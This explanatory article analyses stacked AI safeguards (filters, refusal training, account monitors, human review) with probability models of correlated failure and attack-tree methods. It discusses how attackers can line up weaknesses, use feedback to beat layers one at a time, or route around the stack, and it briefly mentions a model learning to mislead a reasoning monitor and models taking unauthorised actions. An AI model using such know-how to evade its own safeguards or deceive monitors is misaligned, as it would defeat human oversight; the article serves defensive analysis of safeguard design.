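# Layered AI safeguards: when their strength compounds and when it collapses

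## What a stack of safeguards is and four ways its strength can combine

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on one safeguard. A chatbot may have a filter on incoming messages, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, another filter on the answers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Each safeguard is a layer, and a stack is a set of layers that guard against the same harm, arranged so that an attack must pass all of them. Developers expect the stack to be much stronger than any single layer, and sometimes it is. Ten mediocre layers can in principle let through only one attack in ten billion, but they can also do no better than one of them alone. The stack's strength depends on how the layers' failures relate to each other and how much room the attacker has to exploit them.

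### The path of a request

A request to a commercial chatbot first goes to an input filter, a program that checks the message and blocks it if it looks dangerous. These filters are often language models themselves. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic runs several at once while the conversation continues as normal, each a version of Claude with a prompt or extra training for one kind of violation. If the filter doesn't block the message, it reaches the main model. The next layer is that model's refusal training, which uses examples of attacks, among other data, to teach it to decline harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer and can stop it before it reaches the user.

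The remaining layers work over longer periods. A monitor looks across an account's conversations for patterns that no single message reveals. Human reviewers examine what the monitor flags and decide whether to suspend the account. Periodic audits check whether the other layers work as the developer believes they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, describes most of these safeguards and a weakness of each. Filters use computing power and some attacks get past them, some misuse is hard to spot in user activity, and people are too slow to check a chat service with millions of users. External audits of developers' safety frameworks had no standard form when the report came out.

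The input filter, the refusal training and the output filter act before the user has anything harmful in hand. The monitor, the reviewers and the auditors mostly act afterwards, when they cannot take back an answer but can prevent the next one. Whether that is soon enough depends on the harm. A monitor that reacts the next day is too late if a single answer does the damage, but it may stop an attacker who needs weeks of assistance before anyone gets hurt. Human review can also happen before an AI acts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers whose AI agents must wait for a person to confirm a plan before carrying it out. Any estimate of a stack's strength therefore has to start by naming the harm and counting only the layers that act in time to prevent it.

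The attacker can also be the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, covers both malicious users and the possibility that the model takes harmful actions without authorisation. The main protection against such actions is the model's own good behaviour, and rapid detection and containment are secondary.

Adding layers also increases false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or the model declines. This happens because a harmless request has to pass every filter too. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) work through an example with invented but plausible rates, in which an input filter and an output filter together block 4.9 percent of legitimate requests. A developer can accept more false refusals in exchange for fewer misses. Anthropic released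 its Fable 5 model with a deliberately broad biology filter and set about narrowing it later, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

This arrangement is generally called defence in depth, a term that comes from the First World War. As the historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *Defense in Depth*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page, the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy could not win by breaking through the front line. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, adopted the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. By 1965 the chairman of the Atomic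 Energy Commission had applied the term to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

Nuclear engineers ask for more than multiple barriers. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, distinguishes redundancy (several pumps instead of one), independence (each pump has its own piping and compartment) and diversity (some pumps run on electric motors, others on steam). Two identical pumps on one pipe are redundant but neither independent nor diverse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey on AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, similarly recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component does not defeat them all.

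The Swiss cheese picture grew out of the nuclear idea. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and the psychologist James Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee suggested the cheese image in the early 1990s. Reason (2000) published the famous version for doctors in *Human error*. In it, each defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

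AI safety has adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the Swiss cheese diagram. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the diagram to illustrate its claim that current techniques all have flaws but that layering them can give much stronger protection. It compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none of them works completely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses defence in depth to organise the field's whole research agenda, from risk assessment to the resilience of society.

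Unlike a germ, an attacker can look for the holes in an AI system's safeguards and line them up on purpose. Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that Reason's picture is about chance, "as opposed to deliberate action". People who use the picture also disagree about its lesson. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well; 89 percent thought that plugging a hole would make a system safer, but only 32 percent thought the same of adding a slice. AI developers mostly propose adding slices, so it is important to know when that helps.

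### Miss rates and attacker costs

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. If a filter receives 1,000 harmful requests and lets 300 through, its miss rate is 30 percent. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer in the stack lets through. The separate miss rates aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on whether the layers miss the same cases.

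A layer's miss rate also depends on the requests it is tested on, and different requests can sometimes change it drastically. This is a serious problem with an adaptive attacker, who adjusts to the particular safeguards in place and so supplies the cases that the test set lacked. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which several layers together were still vulnerable to attacks designed to break each of them.

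When attackers can try again, attacker cost (the time, money or number of attempts they need to get through) is often the more useful measure. If a stack lets through 6 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 46 percent chance of at least one success. Bengio and colleagues report a similar rate for models released up to mid-2025, where attackers with ten tries got a prompt injection (an input crafted to circumvent the safeguards) to work about half the time.

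### Four combination rules

An example stack has three layers: a model that misses 40 percent of attacks, an input filter that misses 30 percent and an output filter that misses 50 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues use these numbers for one class of attack as illustrations, not as measurements.

Miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that has fooled one layer is just as likely as any other attack to fool the next. The joint miss rate is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percent. Most of the optimism about stacks rests on this calculation, which is called the multiplicative prediction. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case. In it, a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent risk, while ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a risk of 1 in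 10 billion.

Even when layers fail independently, a layer helps only against attacks it can detect. The input filter in Darapaneni and colleagues' example rarely catches hostile text that arrives in a document the system retrieves, so adding the filter to the model lowers the attacker's success rate only from 80 percent to 76 percent.

The effort an attack takes adds up across layers if the attacker can beat them one at a time and keep each success. If the model takes two hours to get past, the input filter five and the output filter three, the whole stack takes ten. That is a modest improvement on the five hours the strongest layer takes alone, and each further layer adds only its own time. Effort multiplies when the attacker must beat every layer at once, without feedback. With ten independent layers that each stop nine attempts in ten, this takes ten billion attempts on average. An attacker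 who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can keep whatever worked against the earlier ones, needs about ten attempts per layer, or a hundred in all. An estimate that ignores the information the stack leaks to the attacker can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred million.

The stack is only as strong as its strongest layer if the layers miss the same cases. In the three-layer example, if every attack that gets past the input filter also gets past the other two layers, 30 percent of attacks get through. That is the input filter's own miss rate, so the other two layers add nothing except false refusals. In Dung and Mai's version, ten perfectly correlated safeguards, each with a 10 percent failure rate, leave a risk of 10 percent. Layers usually miss the same cases because of a common-cause failure, which is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Darapaneni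 and colleagues point to layers built from the same family of models, and to input and output filters with the same gaps in the languages they can read. Overlap also limits how much time an attacker needs. If a single method defeats all three layers, the attacker spends five hours on the hardest one and no extra time on the others. Most real stacks are presumably somewhere between full overlap and independence, and formulas for correlated failure can describe these intermediate cases.

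If an attacker can go around the stack, the system is only as strong as its weakest route. Suppose the developer also offers an older interface to the same model, without either filter. The main product still lets through 6 percent of attacks, but anyone who knows about the older interface faces only the model and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Adding more filters to the main product would not change that figure. A single product can also contain more than one route. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, a user who gets the system to fetch documents they have no right to see passes the model and both filters every time, because nothing in the text looks harmful. Only access control on the documents stops this attack, and it misses 2 percent of attempts. Other routes are outside the developer's control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public,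 and run it with no filter or monitor. Bengio and colleagues estimated that such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025.

### Two meanings of collapse

The last two rules describe different failures. A stack whose layers overlap completely is only as strong as its *strongest* layer. If attackers can choose their way in, the system is only as strong as its weakest *route*, however good the stack on the other routes may be. People who doubt stacks sometimes warn that they "collapse to the weakest layer", a phrase that confuses the two failures.

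Overlap alone cannot reduce a stack to the strength of its weakest layer, because any attack that gets through the whole stack must also get through the strongest layer. The joint miss rate therefore cannot exceed the strongest layer's miss rate, which is 30 percent in the running example, however correlated the layers are. Overlap calls for a different kind of layer, with different blind spots, which can be worth adding even if it is weak. A way round calls for closing or guarding the route, and adding layers elsewhere will not substitute for that. Choosing which route to close or guard is a problem of finding the easiest paths for an attacker.

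The bound rests on one assumption, that the layers do not interfere with each other, meaning that each misses the same cases inside the stack as it would alone. Suppose a reviewer who reads every exchange misses 20 percent of harmful ones, and the developer adds a filter that misses 30 percent. If the reviewer comes to trust the filter and stops reading whatever it has cleared, the stack misses at least 30 percent, which is worse than the reviewer alone. If the reviewer also catches everything the filter flags, the stack misses exactly what the filter misses, so it has collapsed to its weakest layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves, called automation bias, among the main limits of human oversight. It also gives another example of interference, from training. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can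 catch misbehaviour, but if developers train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, the model can learn to mislead the monitor.

Interference is worst when the failure of one layer disables the others. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where operators violated plant procedures and turned off one safety system after another. The reactor had several layers of protection, but the same few people could disable them.

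## Probability models of layers that fail together

For two layers, one formula covers the whole range from independence to complete overlap. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful cases, and φ is their failure correlation (0 when their misses are unrelated, 1 when they miss exactly the same cases), then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the multiplicative prediction and the second is the penalty for correlation. The square root comes from the definition of φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient with a miss scored as 1 and a catch as 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, apply the formula to safeguards around language models and note that it is exact if both layers face the same inputs.

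If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, they jointly miss 1 percent when the correlation φ between their misses is 0, 3.7 percent when φ is 0.3, and 10 percent when φ is 1. A correlation of 0.3 therefore nearly quadruples the joint miss rate. The relative increase is larger for better layers. With φ still at 0.3, the joint miss rate is 31 times what it would be for independent layers if each layer misses 1 percent, and about 300 times if each misses 0.1 percent. The second layer is still worth having, since in the first example it cuts misses from 10 percent to 3.7 percent at a φ of 0.3. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but does not remove it, as long as that layer blocks something the first one admits.

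### The limits of φ

φ cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ, because a layer that misses 30 percent of attacks and a layer that misses 50 percent cannot miss exactly the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of automated checks on the actions of AI agents, gives the ceiling. When p₁ is the smaller miss rate, it is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For miss rates of 30 and 50 percent this comes to 0.65. At that value every attack that fools the better layer also fools the worse one, which then adds nothing.

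The ceiling can be very low. If one layer misses 1 percent of attacks and the other misses 50 percent, φ is only 0.10 even when the second layer misses everything the first does, and a reader could easily mistake that for near-independence. Yang therefore reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its ceiling.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often three layers fail together. If three layers each miss half of all attacks and φ is 0 for every pair, the three can jointly miss anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of attacks, while multiplying their miss rates predicts 12.5 percent. Real stacks also often run in sequence. If one layer rewrites a prompt or adds text to it, the next layer receives a different input, and the formula no longer applies.

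### How difficulty alone produces correlation

Two layers that share no code, training data or designer can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90 percent of attacks are crude and each layer misses 2 percent of those, while 10 percent are skilful and each layer misses 82 percent of those. Within each group, the layers err independently. Each layer misses 10 percent of attacks overall (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82), so multiplying the two overall miss rates would suggest that both layers miss 1 percent of attacks. They actually both miss 6.8 percent (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), and the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.64.

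This happens because the first layer changes the mix of attacks. Skilful attacks make up a tenth of all attacks but 82 percent of those that get past the first layer. The second layer therefore faces a much harder set than the one on which its 10 percent figure was measured.

Eckhardt and Lee derived the general result in 1985 for separately written computer programs. A case's difficulty is the chance that a layer of a given kind misses it. The joint miss rate of two such layers is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty can only raise the joint miss rate above the product of the two layers' individual miss rates.

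Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed in different ways, which may find different cases hard. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the second layer works differently from the first and misses 1 percent of the skilful attacks and 11 percent of the crude ones. It still misses 10 percent overall, but the pair now misses only 0.28 percent, compared with 1 percent if the layers failed independently. This is the main theoretical argument for stacking different kinds of layers, though it depends on the layers finding different cases hard.

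In the difficulty model, the measured φ depends on the test set as well as the layers. If only 1 percent of the test attacks are skilful, the original pair has a φ of 0.23. If all of them are skilful, as they would be from an attacker who sends nothing else, φ is 0 and the layers fail independently, but the pair still misses 67 percent of the attacks.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone stacked AI safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, which run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

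Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

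Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to the blog post Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so using programmers at separate universities didn't prevent them.

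Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment with six programs had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not published the figures needed to test whether its programs failed independently.

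Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which came out of a NASA project, also found that failures were not independent. The project used 20 programs and a development process close to the one the critics favoured, and one of those critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

However, they rejected independence only for one small program, and they did not say that redundancy was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004 percent, an improvement of about 17 times. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, independence would have given an improvement of roughly 600 times.

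Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if they failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Writing the programs in different languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted 424 to 426 inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed together, for each of the three languages, so the inputs must be almost the same across languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

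*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the gain from voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, groups of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the expected gain. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30 percent.

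None of these experiments can fully separate shared mistakes from uneven difficulty. Knight and Leveson's independence model assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input, so a few hard inputs would produce more joint failures than the model predicts even if the programmers shared no misconceptions. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The cause matters a great deal when deciding what to add to a stack, though not when measuring how often the stack fails.

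Testing also becomes impractical when the claimed failure rate is very small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that the ten-layer stack lets through at most one attack in ten billion, a tester would have to run about 30 billion attacks without any getting through.

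### The beta factor

Reliability engineers allow for joint failure more simply, with a beta factor, β, which is the share of one component's failures that are common-cause failures. In the simplest version, n layers that each miss a share p together miss about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. With p at 10 percent and β at 0.3, two layers miss 3.5 percent. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so three layers miss 3.03 percent and ten miss 3.00 percent.

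Under the difficulty model, by contrast, adding layers still helps. In the example with crude and skilful attacks, a third layer of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate from 6.8 to 5.5 percent, and each further layer removes about 18 percent of the remaining misses. Ten layers miss 1.4 percent of attacks, far more than the multiplicative prediction of one in ten billion. Under the beta factor model, later layers contribute almost nothing, and the developer should find and remove the common cause. Measuring the joint miss rate of two layers is not enough to determine which model applies, because both can be fitted to any rate between the multiplicative prediction and complete overlap.

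β also suits accidents better than attacks. A flood doesn't become more common because it disables every pump in the building. A method that defeats every filter does become more common once attackers hear of it, so a β estimated from last year's attacks may be much too low for next year's.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

φ describes pairs, and most stacks have more than two layers. Yang proposes a measure for stacks of any size: the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate observed, if each of them had the stack's typical miss rate. The formula is

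multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two layers that each miss 10 percent and jointly miss 1 percent count as two. If they jointly miss 6.8 percent, as in the difficulty example, they count as about 1.17. Ten such layers count as 1.9.

| Two layers that each miss 10 percent | Joint miss rate | φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
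|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 0 | 2.00 |
| Beta factor of 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| Crude and skilful attacks | 6.8% | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| Complete overlap | 10.0% | 1 | 1.00 |

The measure is lowest when the layers overlap completely. The joint miss rate then equals that of the best layer, so this minimum, or floor, is ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g). The floor is 1 if all the layers have the same miss rate and higher if they don't. For layers that miss 1 percent and 50 percent, it is 1.74, even though the second layer catches nothing that the first one lets through. Without the floor, a reader might take 1.74 to mean that the pair is close to two independent layers, so Yang reports the floor next to every value.

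A stack with a higher count can still miss more attacks. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as two and together let through 25 percent, while the pair in the difficulty example counts as only 1.17 and lets through 6.8 percent. The count measures how independent the layers are, so anyone choosing between stacks also needs the joint miss rate.

### False alarms combine the other way

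The stack blocks a harmless request if even one layer flags it. If each of n layers independently flags a share f of harmless requests, the stack blocks 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of them. Ten independent layers with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent each block 9.6 percent of harmless requests. If all ten flag the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1 percent. Ideal layers would therefore miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

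Developers can usually tolerate only so many false refusals, which reduces the value of an extra layer. If ten independent layers together may wrongly block only 1 percent of harmless requests, each may wrongly block only about 0.1 percent. The developer has to make each layer less strict, so each one misses more attacks.

If the developer holds the total rate of false refusals fixed, adding a layer can weaken a stack even when the layers don't interfere with each other. The effect depends on how well the layers separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose each layer gives every request a danger score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. A single layer blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and misses 10 percent of attacks. If the developer adds a second layer of the same quality and keeps total false refusals at 1 percent, each layer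 can block only about 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and its miss rate rises to 15 percent. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 2.3 percent of attacks. But if φ, the correlation between the layers' misses, is above 0.6, the pair misses more than 10 percent, which is worse than the single layer.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer stack around government chatbots. Patil assumes false-alarm rates of 0 to 3.5 percent per layer and calculates that the stack would block 7.8 percent of legitimate requests, which the paper calls unacceptable for a public service. The design therefore lets some layers raise a flag that leads to a block only when other evidence supports it. With this rule, four of the layers in a simulation blocked only 2.9 percent of harmless conversations, although they flagged 13.8 percent. They also blocked only 29.3 percent of attacks, although they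 flagged 72.9 percent. Patil expects the remaining layers, which include human review, to deal with the attacks that were flagged but not blocked, but the simulation did not include those layers.

### A strength calculated from assumed correlations

*CivicShield* also includes a kind of calculation often used to support claims about stacks. It considers an attack that escalates over several messages and must pass four layers, with assumed miss rates of 30 percent for a filter that judges meaning, 15 percent for a tracker of the conversation's risk, 20 percent for an anomaly detector and 5 percent for human review. Multiplying these rates gives 0.045 percent. Because the layers may fail together, Patil interpolates between this product and the miss rate of the worst layer, using an assumed correlation between 0 and 1. The published results are 0.8 percent for a correlation of 0.3, 3.5 percent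 for 0.5 and 8.2 percent for 0.7.

These figures don't follow from the formula, which gives about 0.3, 1.2 and 4.3 percent. The formula is also wrong at a correlation of 1, where it gives 30 percent, the miss rate of the weakest layer. With complete overlap, the stack would be as good as its strongest layer. If human review misses only 5 percent of these attacks, the joint miss rate can't reach 8.2 percent, whatever the correlation.

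Both errors make the stack look weaker than the assumptions imply, but a larger error makes it look stronger. Patil justifies the 5 percent by saying that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases, but an attack that the first three layers all miss never reaches a reviewer. Suppose the three automated layers are independent and pass everything they flag to a reviewer, who wrongly clears 5 percent of it. The stack then misses the 0.9 percent of attacks that nobody flags and about 5 percent of the rest, or 5.9 percent in total. If the automated layers instead block whatever they flag without asking a reviewer, the stack misses 0.9 percent. These figures are 130 times and 20 times the product of the four miss rates, before accounting for any correlation between layers.

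Patil also gives a theoretical reason to expect low correlation. The layers borrow from different fields and examine different features of a conversation, and a proposition in the paper limits their failure correlation according to how much information those features share. The proposition is false as stated. Suppose two layers each examine ten independent yes-or-no features of an attack, each equally likely to be present or absent, and have only one feature in common. If both layers miss an attack exactly when that feature is present, they share only a tenth of their information but always fail together. Their φ is therefore 1, while even the looser version of Patil's limit would put it below 0.4.

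The simulation gives some idea of how the layers behave in practice, although it leaves out human review. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the best layer alone caught 70.9 percent and all four together caught 71.2 percent. The HarmBench requests are single messages, unlike the attack in the calculation. The simulated layers caught all 40 of the gradually escalating attacks, but Patil wrote those test cases, and 40 successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9 percent, so they cannot confirm a rate of 0.045 percent.

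Patil acknowledges that the correlation is an estimate and that the results need testing. Until someone measures the correlation, a calculation like this cannot show how strong a stack is, but it can show what a claim of strength depends on. In this calculation, how cases reach the human reviewer matters at least as much as the correlation Patil set out to examine.

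## Attack trees and attack-defense trees

A joint miss rate measures how often attacks get through a stack, but it leaves out the attacker's choices. An attacker can compare methods and pick the easiest, which may defeat several layers at once. An attack tree is a diagram of those choices that breaks the attacker's goal down into steps and alternatives. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) popularised the method with a tree for opening a safe, though engineers had long drawn similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how accidents could happen.

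### The cheapest way to the goal

The root, at the top of the tree, is the attacker's goal. An OR node groups alternatives, any one of which is enough, such as cutting the safe open or learning its combination. An AND node groups steps that are all necessary. For example, to overhear the combination, a thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud. The steps at the ends of the branches are the leaves. The analyst gives each leaf a value, such as the money or time it would take, and calculates the values of all the other nodes from these.

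Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to beat a filter and 30 to beat a monitor (the numbers are invented). Getting through the stack means beating both layers, so the two steps are children of an AND node and their hours add up to 70. Now suppose the developer built both layers from the same base model, and 45 hours of work on a weakness in that model produces an attack that defeats both. This attack is an alternative to beating the layers separately, so the root becomes an OR node and has the value of its faster branch, min(70, 45) = 45 hours.

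The filter alone would have held for 40 hours, so the monitor adds only 5. Doubling the filter's 40 hours to 80 wouldn't help either. The separate attacks would then take 110 hours, but the root would stay at 45 because the attacker doesn't use that branch. Something similar happens with Schneier's safe, where the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but opening the safe would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

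### What each rule takes for granted

Analysts can use the same tree to answer several questions, each with its own rules for AND and OR nodes. For the chances of success in this table, suppose that the separate attacks on the filter and the monitor each work 40 percent of the time and the attack on the base model works 25 percent of the time.

| Question | AND node | OR node | Value at the root |
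|---|---|---|---|
| Least total effort | Add | Take the smallest | min(40 + 30, 45) = 45 hours |
| Least elapsed time, with steps done in parallel | Take the largest | Take the smallest | min(max(40, 30), 45) = 40 hours |
| Chance of success if the attacker tries every branch | Multiply | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | 1 − (1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.25) = 37% |
| Chance of success if the attacker tries only the best branch | Multiply | Take the largest | max(0.16, 0.25) = 25% |

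Adding the hours is correct only if no work counts towards both steps and the attacker can beat the layers one at a time. If the attacker has to beat both at once, 70 hours is too low. The ranking of attacks also depends on whether it uses total effort or elapsed time. Two people working in parallel can beat the layers separately in 40 hours, so the attack on the base model is no longer the fastest, though it still takes the least work. A developer who expects to notice an attack within a few days should care more about elapsed time.

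Multiplying the chances at an AND node is correct only if the steps succeed independently, the same condition the multiplicative prediction requires. The rules for OR nodes depend on how many branches the attacker has the resources to try.

Analysts can draw the same attacks as different trees, and the value they calculate shouldn't depend on which tree they draw. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* defines the meaning of a tree as the list of attacks it contains, each a collection of leaves. The example tree contains two attacks, {beat the filter, beat the monitor} and {attack the base model}. Two trees with the same list are equivalent, however their branches are arranged. Mauw and Oostdijk show that equivalent trees get the same value if the order and grouping of branches make no difference to the calculation and AND distributes over OR. Attacker cost meets the last condition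 because x + min(y, z) always equals min(x + y, x + z).

### Defences and counter-attacks

Schneier represented a countermeasure by changing the value of a leaf. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives defences their own nodes. A defence inhibits the attack step it is attached to, so the step succeeds only if the attacker carries it out while the defence is not working. An attack that disables the defence can be attached to it in turn, and so on to any depth. In the paper's example of a data centre, the company hires a guard because burglars can force the locks or get a key. The guard carries keys to every room, so the burglars can now bribe or overpower the guard or steal the keys, and the company responds by installing cameras.

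In the stack example, the developer could rebuild the monitor on a different base model. This defence blocks the 45-hour attack and raises the root's value back to 70 hours. A defence that only slows attackers down needs a counter-attack in the tree. If an updated filter takes 60 extra hours to defeat, the analyst draws the update as a defence and the 60 hours of work as an attack that disables it. Getting past the filter then takes 40 + 60 = 100 hours.

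When a tree includes both an attacker and a defender, a question such as "What are the costs?" becomes ambiguous. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) point out in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* that it doesn't specify whose costs to calculate, or whether to look for the minimum or the average. Their example shows that the effect of a defence also depends on the question. An attacker can get at a server from inside the company for 300 euros, steal the machine for 400, or break in from outside, which a firewall is meant to prevent. The cost calculation assumes the firewall blocks the outside attack, so the minimum cost is 300 euros. The probability calculation gives every basic action, including the firewall, a 40 percent chance of working. The outside attack then succeeds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of the time, and the attacker's overall chance of success is 62 percent.

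AI safeguards are more like the leaky firewall because they all miss some attacks. A cost calculation that deletes every defended step will therefore make a stack of safeguards look stronger than it is.

### Steps that the calculation counts twice

Calculating from the leaves up gives the wrong total when two branches share a step. Suppose the 40 hours for the filter and the 30 hours for the monitor include the same 10 hours of preparation. The attacker does this work only once, so beating the layers separately takes 60 hours, but the calculation counts it twice and gives 70. The error makes no difference while the 45-hour attack is available, since that attack is faster either way. It matters once the developer has rebuilt the monitor and expects the stack to hold for 70 hours.

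Probabilities have the same problem, and Kordy and colleagues warn that their rules apply only to trees without dependent actions. Suppose the shared preparation works half the time and, when it does, the rest of each attack works 80 percent of the time. Each layer's attack then succeeds 40 percent of the time, as in the table. Multiplying the two gives 16 percent for both, which counts the preparation twice and makes the stack look stronger than it is. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 percent.

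The analyst can draw the preparation once, with lines to both branches, which turns the tree into a graph. However, the graph doesn't show whether the attacker has to repeat the step. Mauw and Oostdijk use shared nodes for steps that happen more than once, and their attacks are multisets, collections in which the same item can appear several times. Kordy and colleagues give the example of three doors that open with the same key. The number of doors doesn't affect whether a burglar can get in, but it does affect how long the burglary takes. For work that the attacker does once and reuses, an attack should be an ordinary set, which contains each item only once. The separate attack on the stack is then {preparation, rest of the filter attack, rest of the monitor attack}, which takes 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 hours.

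This correction takes more computation. In a tree, one pass from the leaves to the root finds the cheapest attack. In a graph, a node's value depends on which steps its branches share as well as on the branches' values. Finding the cheapest attack is then NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### What each side spends

A defender's costs combine differently from an attacker's. If an attack needs several steps (AND), the defender only has to block the cheapest one to block. If the attacker has several alternatives (OR), the defender has to block them all, so the costs add up. Mauw and Oostdijk observe that these rules break the condition that AND must distribute over OR. Suppose an attacker has to beat the monitor and can beat the filter by either of two methods. Blocking the attack on the monitor costs 5, and blocking each attack on the filter costs 4. The cheapest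 complete defence therefore costs min(5, 4 + 4) = 5. But if the analyst redraws the tree as two complete attacks, the calculation gives min(5, 4) + min(5, 4) = 8.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, track both sides' costs together. The defender moves first and chooses which defences to buy. The attacker sees them and takes the cheapest attack still available. Each choice of defences therefore gives a pair of numbers, what the defender spends and what the attacker must then spend. The method returns the Pareto front, the set of pairs that no other pair beats. One pair beats a different pair if it costs the defender no more and the attacker no less.

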